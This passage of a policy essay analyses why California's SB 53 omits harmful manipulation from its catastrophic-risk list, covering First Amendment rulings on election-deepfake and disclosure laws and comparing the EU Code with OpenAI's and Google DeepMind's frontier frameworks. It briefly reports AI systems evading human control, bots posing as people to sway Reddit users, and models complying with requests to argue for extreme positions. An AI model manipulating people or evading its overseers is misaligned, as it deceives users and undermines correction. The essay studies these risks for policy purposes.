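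| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity; weapons item requires mass casualties |
| SB 53, March 2025 | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Same as SB 1047 | No open-ended item |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Extortion, theft (including by deception), serious or violent felonies | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
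| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Murder, assault, extortion, theft (including by false pretense) | "Single incident"; exclusions for public information and lawful federal activity |

The open-ended item was removed before the Governor's experts issued their final report, and when the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to SB 53. Neither the report nor that summer's lobbying over the bill can therefore explain the removal. Wiener may have dropped the item because it had caused trouble the year before.

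In June, the experts on the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) published a report recommending that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to put their advice on transparency into law.

The Assembly committee's staff used the marginal-risk test to justify the list, arguing that each listed act would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. The argument holds for nerve agents and large cyberattacks, but not for theft by false pretense, which has never required expert knowledge.

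Manipulation might well have passed the same test on the staff's own evidence. Their July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), and the one from September both put propaganda and misinformation first among the malicious uses of frontier models, ahead of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The staff cited research in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans, particularly when they had personal information about their targets. They also described a secret experiment on Reddit in which bots posed as real people to change users' minds, including one that posed as a Black man criticizing the Black Lives Matter movement. The staff wrote that such methods "could undermine democratic institutions" at scale. The definition they presented a few pages later omits this danger, and they didn't explain why.

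The legislature's own findings are narrower, giving "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as examples of catastrophic risk. These match a line in the experts' report about risks with "unclear but growing evidence", which Wiener and the bill's co-sponsors cited in July. The July draft accordingly referred to "growing evidence" of catastrophic risks, but the final text refers only to "concern".

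### What supporters and opponents wanted

Supporters of SB 53 presented its narrowness as a strength. The co-sponsors, led by the Secure AI Project, wrote that the bill targeted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and required large companies to do little more than they already did voluntarily. Anthropic supported it as a set of disclosure rules without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and described the risks it covered as mass casualties and substantial monetary damages. After the vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office emphasized transparency, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster.

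Opponents thought even this definition was too broad. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called it vague and objected to "highly abstract risks" such as a model evading human control. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the words "scheme, or course of conduct" vastly expanded the bill. It also asked the legislature to exclude blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, publicly available data, non-material contributions and cyber threats.

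By September, the legislature had made about half of the changes the coalition wanted. It had deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" and excluded public information, lawful federal activity and non-material contributions. The committee's staff said the bill had been narrowed to address the opposition's concerns. The bill still covered extortion, fraud and cyberattacks, but no longer covered a model that only helped someone carry out a cyberattack.

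The late changes also removed the provision from which the public would have learned most about a model's ability to deceive. Under amendments that Wiener accepted in July, a company would have set thresholds for "dangerous capabilities", including the ability to commit theft by false pretense with limited human intervention. It would have had to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one. The state could then have learned that a model was able to defraud people before it defrauded anyone. The September text merged dangerous capabilities into catastrophic risk and dropped this reporting duty. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that, at an event that November, Wiener seemed unfamiliar with significant revisions to the bill.

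Nobody appears to have proposed adding manipulation. It is not a listed harm in any of the versions in the table, and nobody asked for it in the letters that the Assembly committee quoted. Groups that might have asked for it supported the bill, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had criticized a draft of the EU's Code and registered its support for SB 53. Supporters had just seen Newsom veto a stronger bill, so they had little reason to risk the new one over a harm that is hard to define.

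The legislature would have to pass a new law to add a harm to the definition. Even the July draft, which would have let the attorney general change which companies the act covered, gave officials no power to change the list of harms.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier models, takes the same approach. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with the version of the act that New York's legislature passed in mid-2025 and found that the two bills defined the risks similarly. They differed more on procedure. New York's bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, for example, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

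## California's election-deepfake laws in court and the First Amendment explanation

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may explain why SB 53 leaves out manipulation. It bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts have used it to block several California laws on political content. Those cases show how hard it would be to add manipulation to SB 53, but not that the legislature left it out for this reason.

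### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment binds the states as well as the federal government. Judges first look at whether a law is *content-based*, meaning it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on using loudspeakers to criticize the mayor is content-based, while a ban on all loudspeakers after midnight isn't. The ban on criticism also favours one viewpoint, which judges treat as worse. A content-based law usually has to pass *strict scrutiny*, which few laws do. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the means that restrict speech least.

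Political speech gets the strongest protection, even when it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The exceptions, such as fraud and defamation, are old and narrow, and they generally require that the lie harm someone. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about marketing drugs to doctors, the Court held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. That holding is a serious obstacle to an American law against AI that is too persuasive.

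The First Amendment also limits laws that force people to speak. A state that orders a company to publish a report is regulating the company's speech, so a law can be unconstitutional even if it bans nothing.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, separately protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It overrides state laws that conflict with it.

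### AB 2839 and the Harris parody

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but Governor Newsom denounced it. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running timeline by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

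One of the bills, AB 2839, targeted people who post deepfakes. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* quotes the legislature's summary, which says the bill barred anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing election communications with "materially deceptive content" within 120 days of an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. Deceptive content meant audio or video that a reasonable person would wrongly take for a genuine recording. It included fakes of candidates that were likely to harm their reputation or chances, and fakes about ballots or voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Satire needed a disclaimer, and anyone who received a banned fake could sue for damages.

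Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and permanently on 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025). He found that it was content-based because it applied only to certain political topics. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate, as a video of a senator pushing a child into the water would, but not fakes that helped one, as a video of the senator rescuing the drowning child would.

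California argued that AB 2839 resembled the old First Amendment exceptions for fraud and defamation. The judge disagreed, because fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and only the injured person can sue for defamation. AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, and it let almost anyone sue.

Mendez agreed with California that deepfakes endanger elections, and he found that protecting elections from them was a compelling interest. The state had pointed to robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote, and to research showing that deepfakes can change voters' behaviour and trust. But the law failed because California hadn't shown that milder measures wouldn't work. He mentioned existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, as well as fact-checking, public education and replies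 from other speakers.

The two sides' experts disagreed about fact-checking. California's expert testified that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too quickly for a government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. The judge sided with the plaintiffs.

Community Notes works on public posts, where other readers can see a falsehood and correct it. Nobody else sees a private conversation between a chatbot and one voter, so if California ever had to defend a law on conversational manipulation, it could argue more convincingly than it could for election deepfakes that counter-speech would fail.

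The judge also suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or lies that cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could also let only candidates who suffered real harm sue. The consultant in the previous section, who used a model posing as a neighbour to deceive three million voters, would break the first of these laws only if the lies concerned the voting process. None of the suggestions would ban using deception to change voters' opinions of a candidate, though a candidate who was harmed could sue.

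Mendez rejected the law's disclaimer requirement for satire as well. He treated it as compelled speech and applied strict scrutiny. The disclaimer had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many of the videos, and he wrote that it "would kill the joke". He also found the law unconstitutionally vague, and invalid under California's constitution, which protects speech at least as strongly as the federal one.

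### AB 2655 and the platforms' immunity

The second bill, AB 2655, regulated platforms. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed by X Corp., which sued to stop the law, platforms with at least a million Californian users had to let people report deceptive election content, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label whatever met the definition. If they didn't, certain people and state officials could ask a court to force them. X Corp. argues that the burden would be enormous because the law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, as well as elected officials, who could number in the hundreds of thousands nationwide.

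Mendez struck down AB 2655 on 5 August 2025 (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). He relied only on Section 230, and Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban* reports that he left the free-speech arguments undecided. The case therefore doesn't establish that the First Amendment forbids a duty to remove deepfakes, although people often cite the two rulings together as if it did.

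California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The state argues that AB 2655 doesn't penalize platforms for their decisions as publishers, because it leaves them no choice about what to remove. It also argues that AB 2655 only requires platforms to obey the law. X Corp. replies that Section 230 prevents states from taking away a platform's choice, and that the second argument would defeat the immunity whenever a state wrote its demands into a statute. X Corp. seems right about the second argument, since otherwise Section 230 could never stop a state law.

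According to a timeline from Kohls's lawyers, the state appealed on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026, and the plaintiffs filed their answers on 11 March. The timeline lists no decision. It describes the answers as dealing only with AB 2655, so the ruling against AB 2839 appears to stand. Some of the plaintiffs also ask the appeals court to find that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, a question Mendez left open.

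Section 230 would probably matter less for a rule on frontier models, because it protects a company from liability for content that someone else provided, and a chatbot generates its own replies. Courts have not settled whether it covers those replies, but a developer would have a stronger defense under the First Amendment.

### AB 587 and reports on disputed content

AB 587, a 2022 California law, required large social media companies to send the attorney general a report on their terms of service twice a year, but it did not restrict any posts. The report had to cover whether and how the companies defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and what they did about each.

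X Corp. sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the reporting categories (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). California gave them up when it settled the case in February 2025. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in their commentary on compelled disclosure law, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, that the result depended on which of three tests the judges chose.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
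|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Required business disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden | The law survives |

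The lower court had used the lenient *Zauderer* test, but the appeals court used strict scrutiny because the reports required companies to speak about "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It suggested that a state could require a platform to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. AB 587 went further by making each company explain itself in categories chosen by the state, including two information harms, disinformation and foreign political interference.

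### Could California require reports on manipulation?

If the legislature added harmful manipulation to SB 53's list and changed nothing else, a large developer would have to publish a summary of its assessment of how far its models could distort people's beliefs. To write it, the company would have to decide when influencing a voter becomes distorting her beliefs. AB 587 required a similar judgement about misinformation, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny again.

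A Ninth Circuit ruling on a California child online safety law is an even closer parallel. The law required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the court blocked this requirement because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. It did so even though the reports went confidentially to the attorney general on request. California therefore probably couldn't avoid the First Amendment problem by having developers send their manipulation assessments to a state office, as European companies send theirs to the AI Office.

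A narrower duty might survive a First Amendment challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to connect the disclosure to the product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. California could require a developer that has tested its model's persuasiveness to publish the method and the result, for example that support for a policy rose four points after a ten-minute conversation. The public would learn something useful without the company having to state whether the model had manipulated anyone. But the disclosure would not address whether the influence was harmful, which is the central question in the EU's entry.

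A duty to publish weapons assessments is safer under the First Amendment because a company takes no side in a political dispute by reporting whether its model helps people make nerve gas. In defending SB 53, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recalled that tobacco companies hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The comparison fits because courts have upheld cigarette warnings under the *Zauderer* test. SB 53 is also easier to defend because it sets no standard for the assessments and lets each developer describe its own thresholds and methods.

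SB 53 could still lose a First Amendment challenge. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about the risk of a model escaping human control, which is one of the risks SB 53 lists. Business groups have also challenged California's climate disclosure rules as compelled speech. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations, but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. SB 53's risk summaries resemble the climate-risk reports more than the emissions figures.

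### The lawsuit that could reach SB 53

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 itself. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July 2026, reports no suit against it but lists it, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, among the laws that another case could undo.

That case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) gives the history of the case. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that he saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win.

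Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he applied the *Central Hudson* test. The company had argued that the law was an attempt to root out bias in training data. He rejected this argument because the language about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and the statute did not require companies to report on bias. A manipulation entry in SB 53 would lack this defence, because the politically sensitive subject would be in the statute itself.

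The appeal could matter more than the original decision. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, almost any disclosure law might be at risk, and even the *Central Hudson* test would give companies a better basis for suing. The Knight First Amendment Institute usually defends speakers against governments, but its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief in which it argues that states should have substantial leeway to pass such laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who filed another brief on California's side, told Transformer that he expected the state to win. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reported that the company put its case to the appeals court on 18 November and that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

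### Is a chatbot's output speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment applies to what is being regulated. It clearly applies to Kohls, who used AI as a tool to make a video he had planned. Judge Mendez never suggested that the AI-generated voice weakened his protection. A consultant who directs a model's conversations with voters would presumably have the same protection, except for lies that amount to fraud or defamation.

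The law is less clear when a chatbot writes something no human chose. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, partly because listeners have a right to receive information even if the machine has no rights. They also argued that developers and users may be speaking through the model. Peter Salib replied in 2024 that AI output isn't protected speech, because a developer doesn't know what its model will write and so isn't trying to communicate it.

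Judges have barely begun to address whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about platforms' moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, faced the issue directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

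Under Salib's view, California would have more freedom to regulate how a model behaves, much as it regulates the safety of other products. That view would help less with SB 53, because the act makes companies publish reports, which are the companies' own speech even if the chatbot's replies aren't.

### The influence California does regulate

California has laws against some kinds of AI influence. The older one, SB 1001 of 2018, bans using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about the content of the communication in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable.

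The consultant whose model posed as a neighbour would very likely break SB 1001, but the law would not prohibit the same lies if the model said it was a bot. It applies only to the person who uses the bot, not to platforms or the company that trained the model. The part on elections is content-based, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, but a short notice that an account is automated seems easier to defend than a disclaimer that covers a satirist's whole screen.

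The newer law, SB 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also publish a protocol for handling users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

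An early version of SB 243 went further towards regulating influence. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. China's rules for human-like chatbots kept a comparable ban on inducing dependence.

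SB 1001 and SB 243 mostly regulate deception about who is speaking, and physical or sexual harm to users. Neither prohibits a chatbot that discloses it is a chatbot from gradually changing an adult's political views.

### Did the First Amendment keep manipulation off the list?

At first sight, the timing fits the First Amendment explanation. By the time Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the Ninth Circuit had blocked AB 587's reporting categories and Judge Mendez had provisionally blocked AB 2839. Mendez struck down both deepfake laws in August 2025, shortly before SB 53 passed. Anyone drafting a California technology bill that year had good reason to be careful about political speech.

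But the list of harms is older than these rulings. SB 1047's list already left out persuasion in June 2024, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill. The Supreme Court precedents behind the rulings were well known by then, so fear of them could still have influenced the drafters. But the legislature didn't act as if it was afraid, since in the same session it passed both deepfake laws, which restricted political speech far more directly than a risk assessment would.

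The public record doesn't show that the First Amendment was the reason. The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 never mentions it, and neither do the letters it reprints, one from Anthropic in support and one from business groups that wanted changes. The business groups complained about trade secrets, fines and reporting deadlines, but not about compelled speech, which they had good reason to raise. This evidence is limited because legislators seldom write down why they didn't draft a provision that nobody had proposed, and they may have discussed the legal risk in private.

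The best-documented explanation is SB 1047's influence on its successor, SB 53, which kept most of the old list. But that leaves open why SB 1047 omitted manipulation in 2024, even though its backers knew of the danger. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has warned that in a world full of persuasive AI, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they use most, a warning the committee quoted in 2025. The most likely reason is that SB 1047's drafters thought of catastrophe as mass death or enormous financial damage, and manipulation doesn't directly cause either.

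Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave Wiener a reason to keep SB 53 modest, but the list already left out persuasion by then. Industry pressure did cut a lot from SB 53. In its last weeks, the bill lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. But the bill had no manipulation entry for companies to lobby against.

Weak evidence of harm is a stronger explanation, since the governor had asked for evidence-based rules. The committee's staff described "widespread social harms caused by malicious actors" as less established than harms such as deepfakes and bias. But they also described loss of human control as less established, and the legislature still kept a model's evasion of control on the list. Uncertainty alone therefore can't explain why the social harms were never added.

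The First Amendment better explains why manipulation would be difficult to add now. If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 under a lenient standard, a duty to publish the results of persuasion tests would become much easier to defend. Legislators who still didn't propose one would need a different reason.

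## OpenAI's single framework for California and the EU

A company that offers a frontier model in both California and Europe has to address both lists of harms. OpenAI does this with one document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it released in late May 2026, according to CIO Dive. The framework covers harmful manipulation, as the Code requires, although a year earlier OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own policy.

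### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, determines which dangerous capabilities the company measures before releasing a model and what safeguards a very capable model needs. The first version tracked persuasion, and OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, so in principle it might have had to withhold a model for being too persuasive.

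Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April 2025 and tracks only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
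- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which ones they failed. It stressed the definition of severe harm in the same sentence, so severity was probably the main problem. A manipulated election doesn't directly kill anyone, which also keeps it out of SB 53. Persuasion comes closer to meeting some of the other criteria, because researchers can measure changes in opinion and an election result is very hard to undo.

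OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". When it announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

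The new version has a second list, called "research categories", for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there and left persuasion off both lists. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion, which he had considered one of the best parts of the first version because other laboratories' frameworks lacked it.

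Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported other reactions in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

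Radsch's objection is about harm to particular groups, which OpenAI could say it handles elsewhere. Bogen's is harder to answer, because a company that sets its own list of risks can drop one when measuring it might delay a product, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the reason.

One safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Fortune, defended the change. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which he considered hard to test before release and more "amorphous" than weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2026 framework.

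### One document for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the catastrophic risk framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. In the EU, it is the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code. The Preparedness Framework also remains in force, and OpenAI says that it goes beyond the law in places.

The document uses "systemic risk" to mean both the EU's systemic risk and California's catastrophic risk. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models, including a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. Nearly all of this comes from SB 53, but OpenAI left out the serious injuries that the statute also counts. It also left out the EU's references to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

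Manipulation fits this definition only because the word "including" allows severe harms other than deaths and property losses. But OpenAI sets no measure for those other harms. Its staff can tell whether a cyberattack might cost $1 billion, but the definition has no criterion for deciding whether a four-point shift in an election is severe.

OpenAI has two standards of severity. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would count as severe under the document it wrote for regulators but fall far below the threshold in its own policy. An influence operation that killed nobody would meet neither numerical standard.

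The entry on loss of control shows how OpenAI combined the laws. OpenAI took the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model from the Code and added SB 53's list of crimes committed by a model acting alone. SB 53 has no wording on manipulation, so the manipulation entry follows only the Code, with changes.

### OpenAI's definition and the Code's

OpenAI's version differs from the Code's text in almost every phrase. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) reproduces part of the Code's text as a model for companies.

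| Part of the definition | The Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "enabling the strategic distortion" | "stemming from the strategic distortion" |
| What is distorted | "human behaviour or beliefs" | "human behavior" |
| Who is targeted | "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" | No general statement; "public opinion" in the examples |
| Means | "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" | "influence operations, election interference, or other coordinated campaigns" |
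| Areas of special concern | Multi-turn conversations; influence that people can't reasonably detect | None |
| What is at stake | Democratic processes and fundamental rights | Democratic processes |

OpenAI's omission of "beliefs" may matter less than it seems, since its examples include campaigns to manipulate public opinion. However, the Code's wording would fit better than OpenAI's if a model, outside any coordinated campaign, left many people with a false belief that they didn't act on.

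The omission of decision-makers is more serious. OpenAI's general wording still covers using a model to mislead a minister, but none of the examples resembles this case, so staff who write test scenarios from the definition could easily overlook it.

OpenAI's version is better in one respect, because it names election interference. The EU's drafters had removed this from their entry, and the European Partnership for Democracy wanted them to make it explicit.

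The most important change is that OpenAI lists things organized groups do with a model, while the Code lists things a model can do to a person, such as persuading or deceiving them. A company can test a model for the behaviors in the Code. OpenAI's investigators already look for organized groups among its customers, so its definition suits the remedy it prefers.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's framework sets the risk tiers that the Code requires for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, with three tiers for each. At the second cyber tier, for example, a model removes bottlenecks for small groups that want to scale up their attacks. At the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

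The section on harmful manipulation is one paragraph long and sets no risk tier, although OpenAI writes there that "this risk tier" may change substantially. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is new. Elsewhere in the document, it says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation.

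The newness of the field doesn't fully explain the gap, because OpenAI published its tiers for loss of control even though it also describes most of them as exploratory.

Before a release, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a new tier, then reviews the tiers for each risk and adds a safety margin. But no test result could show that a model had gone too far on manipulation, because OpenAI hasn't defined what would count as too far.

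SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Because OpenAI uses one framework for both California and the EU, California's attorney general might try to enforce a promise about manipulation that state law never required. The current framework promises so little about manipulation that the attorney general would have almost nothing to enforce. A company aware of this risk would have a reason to keep the passage vague.

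### Monitoring after release or testing before it

OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, including influence operations, are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than through testing the model beforehand. This argument has some force because a laboratory test can't show who will send a persuasive message, how many copies they will send or whether they will lie about who they are. A company that monitors its accounts can sometimes find this out.

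But monitoring has large blind spots, some of which OpenAI has described itself. According to its February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, people who abuse its models usually combine them with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages, as one Chinese influence operator did. Each company then sees only part of the operation. It also usually can't see whether the messages changed anyone's mind, because people read them on other platforms. And monitoring can only catch an operation that has already begun.

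Monitoring for misuse would also miss influence that involves no malicious customer. If a popular chatbot gradually moved its ordinary users towards one political party, there would be no suspicious account to close. The Code gives special attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't detect, and this case would involve both.

Tests before release can measure how far a model moves people's opinions in a controlled conversation, and whether it moves them further than its predecessor did. They can also measure how willing a model is to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, even without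 any attempt to get around its safeguards. A developer that found such compliance before release could still retrain the model.

No test can predict who will run a real campaign or how it would go, with rival messages and months of repetition. A company learns how persuasive its model is from testing and who is misusing it from monitoring, so neither can replace the other.

OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks weakens its case further. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so the harm also depends on the user's intentions. OpenAI still tests for this ability before release, sets tiers and monitors accounts afterwards. A better argument for treating manipulation differently is that there is no agreement on how large a shift in opinion is dangerous. But that is a reason to set a provisional limit and revise it, as OpenAI has done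 for loss of control.

### Whether the Code allows the substitution

On a plain reading, the Code's duties to evaluate models and set tiers apply to all four named risks without exception. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which lists the Code's measures beside companies' policies, signatories must establish "clear and measurable thresholds" for every risk they identify.

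METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, interprets the Code the same way. Its example framework, which is not official guidance, always selects the four risks, and the drafting notes call for each to have at least one tier beyond the developer's current capabilities. A separate section adds monitoring after release to the tests.

The public document is only a summary, but the version for the AI Office seems unlikely to contain tiers for manipulation, because the summary describes the whole approach as being at an early stage. Even if the science is too immature for a meaningful tier, as OpenAI might argue, the company could have met the requirement with a rough one, because the Code lets each company write its own tiers.

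OpenAI has promised to check its framework at least once a year and to draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code. The AI Office can also ask why the tiers are missing.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this purpose, including studies with human participants.

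Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, places a model at this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts over their interactions with it. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first general release. If a model reached the level, the company would have to document a case that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and managers would have to accept that case before any outside release.

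Google DeepMind shares some of OpenAI's assumptions. It also calls its approach exploratory, in almost the same words, and argues that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. It therefore recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, whereas OpenAI concludes that it doesn't need a threshold yet.

The threshold is still narrower than the Code's entry because it requires changes in both beliefs and behaviour, while the Code requires a change in either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes "process harms", in which a manipulative technique bypasses a person's reasoning, from "outcome harms", such as financial loss or damage to democracy. The framework covers only outcome harms. In April 2026 the company also introduced lower warning levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It set these levels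 for weapons and for misalignment (models that might undermine human control), but not for manipulation.

The report found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. The model stayed below the alert threshold, which Google DeepMind sets below the critical level as an early warning. Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the company published only a short summary of the same tests for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which crossed no new alert thresholds.

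Gemini 3 Pro also complied with nearly every request to persuade people of extreme positions. The two findings are compatible, because a model can comply with such requests without being unusually persuasive. Under the Code, companies should consider both a model's abilities and its tendencies, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends only on ability.

### Anthropic and xAI

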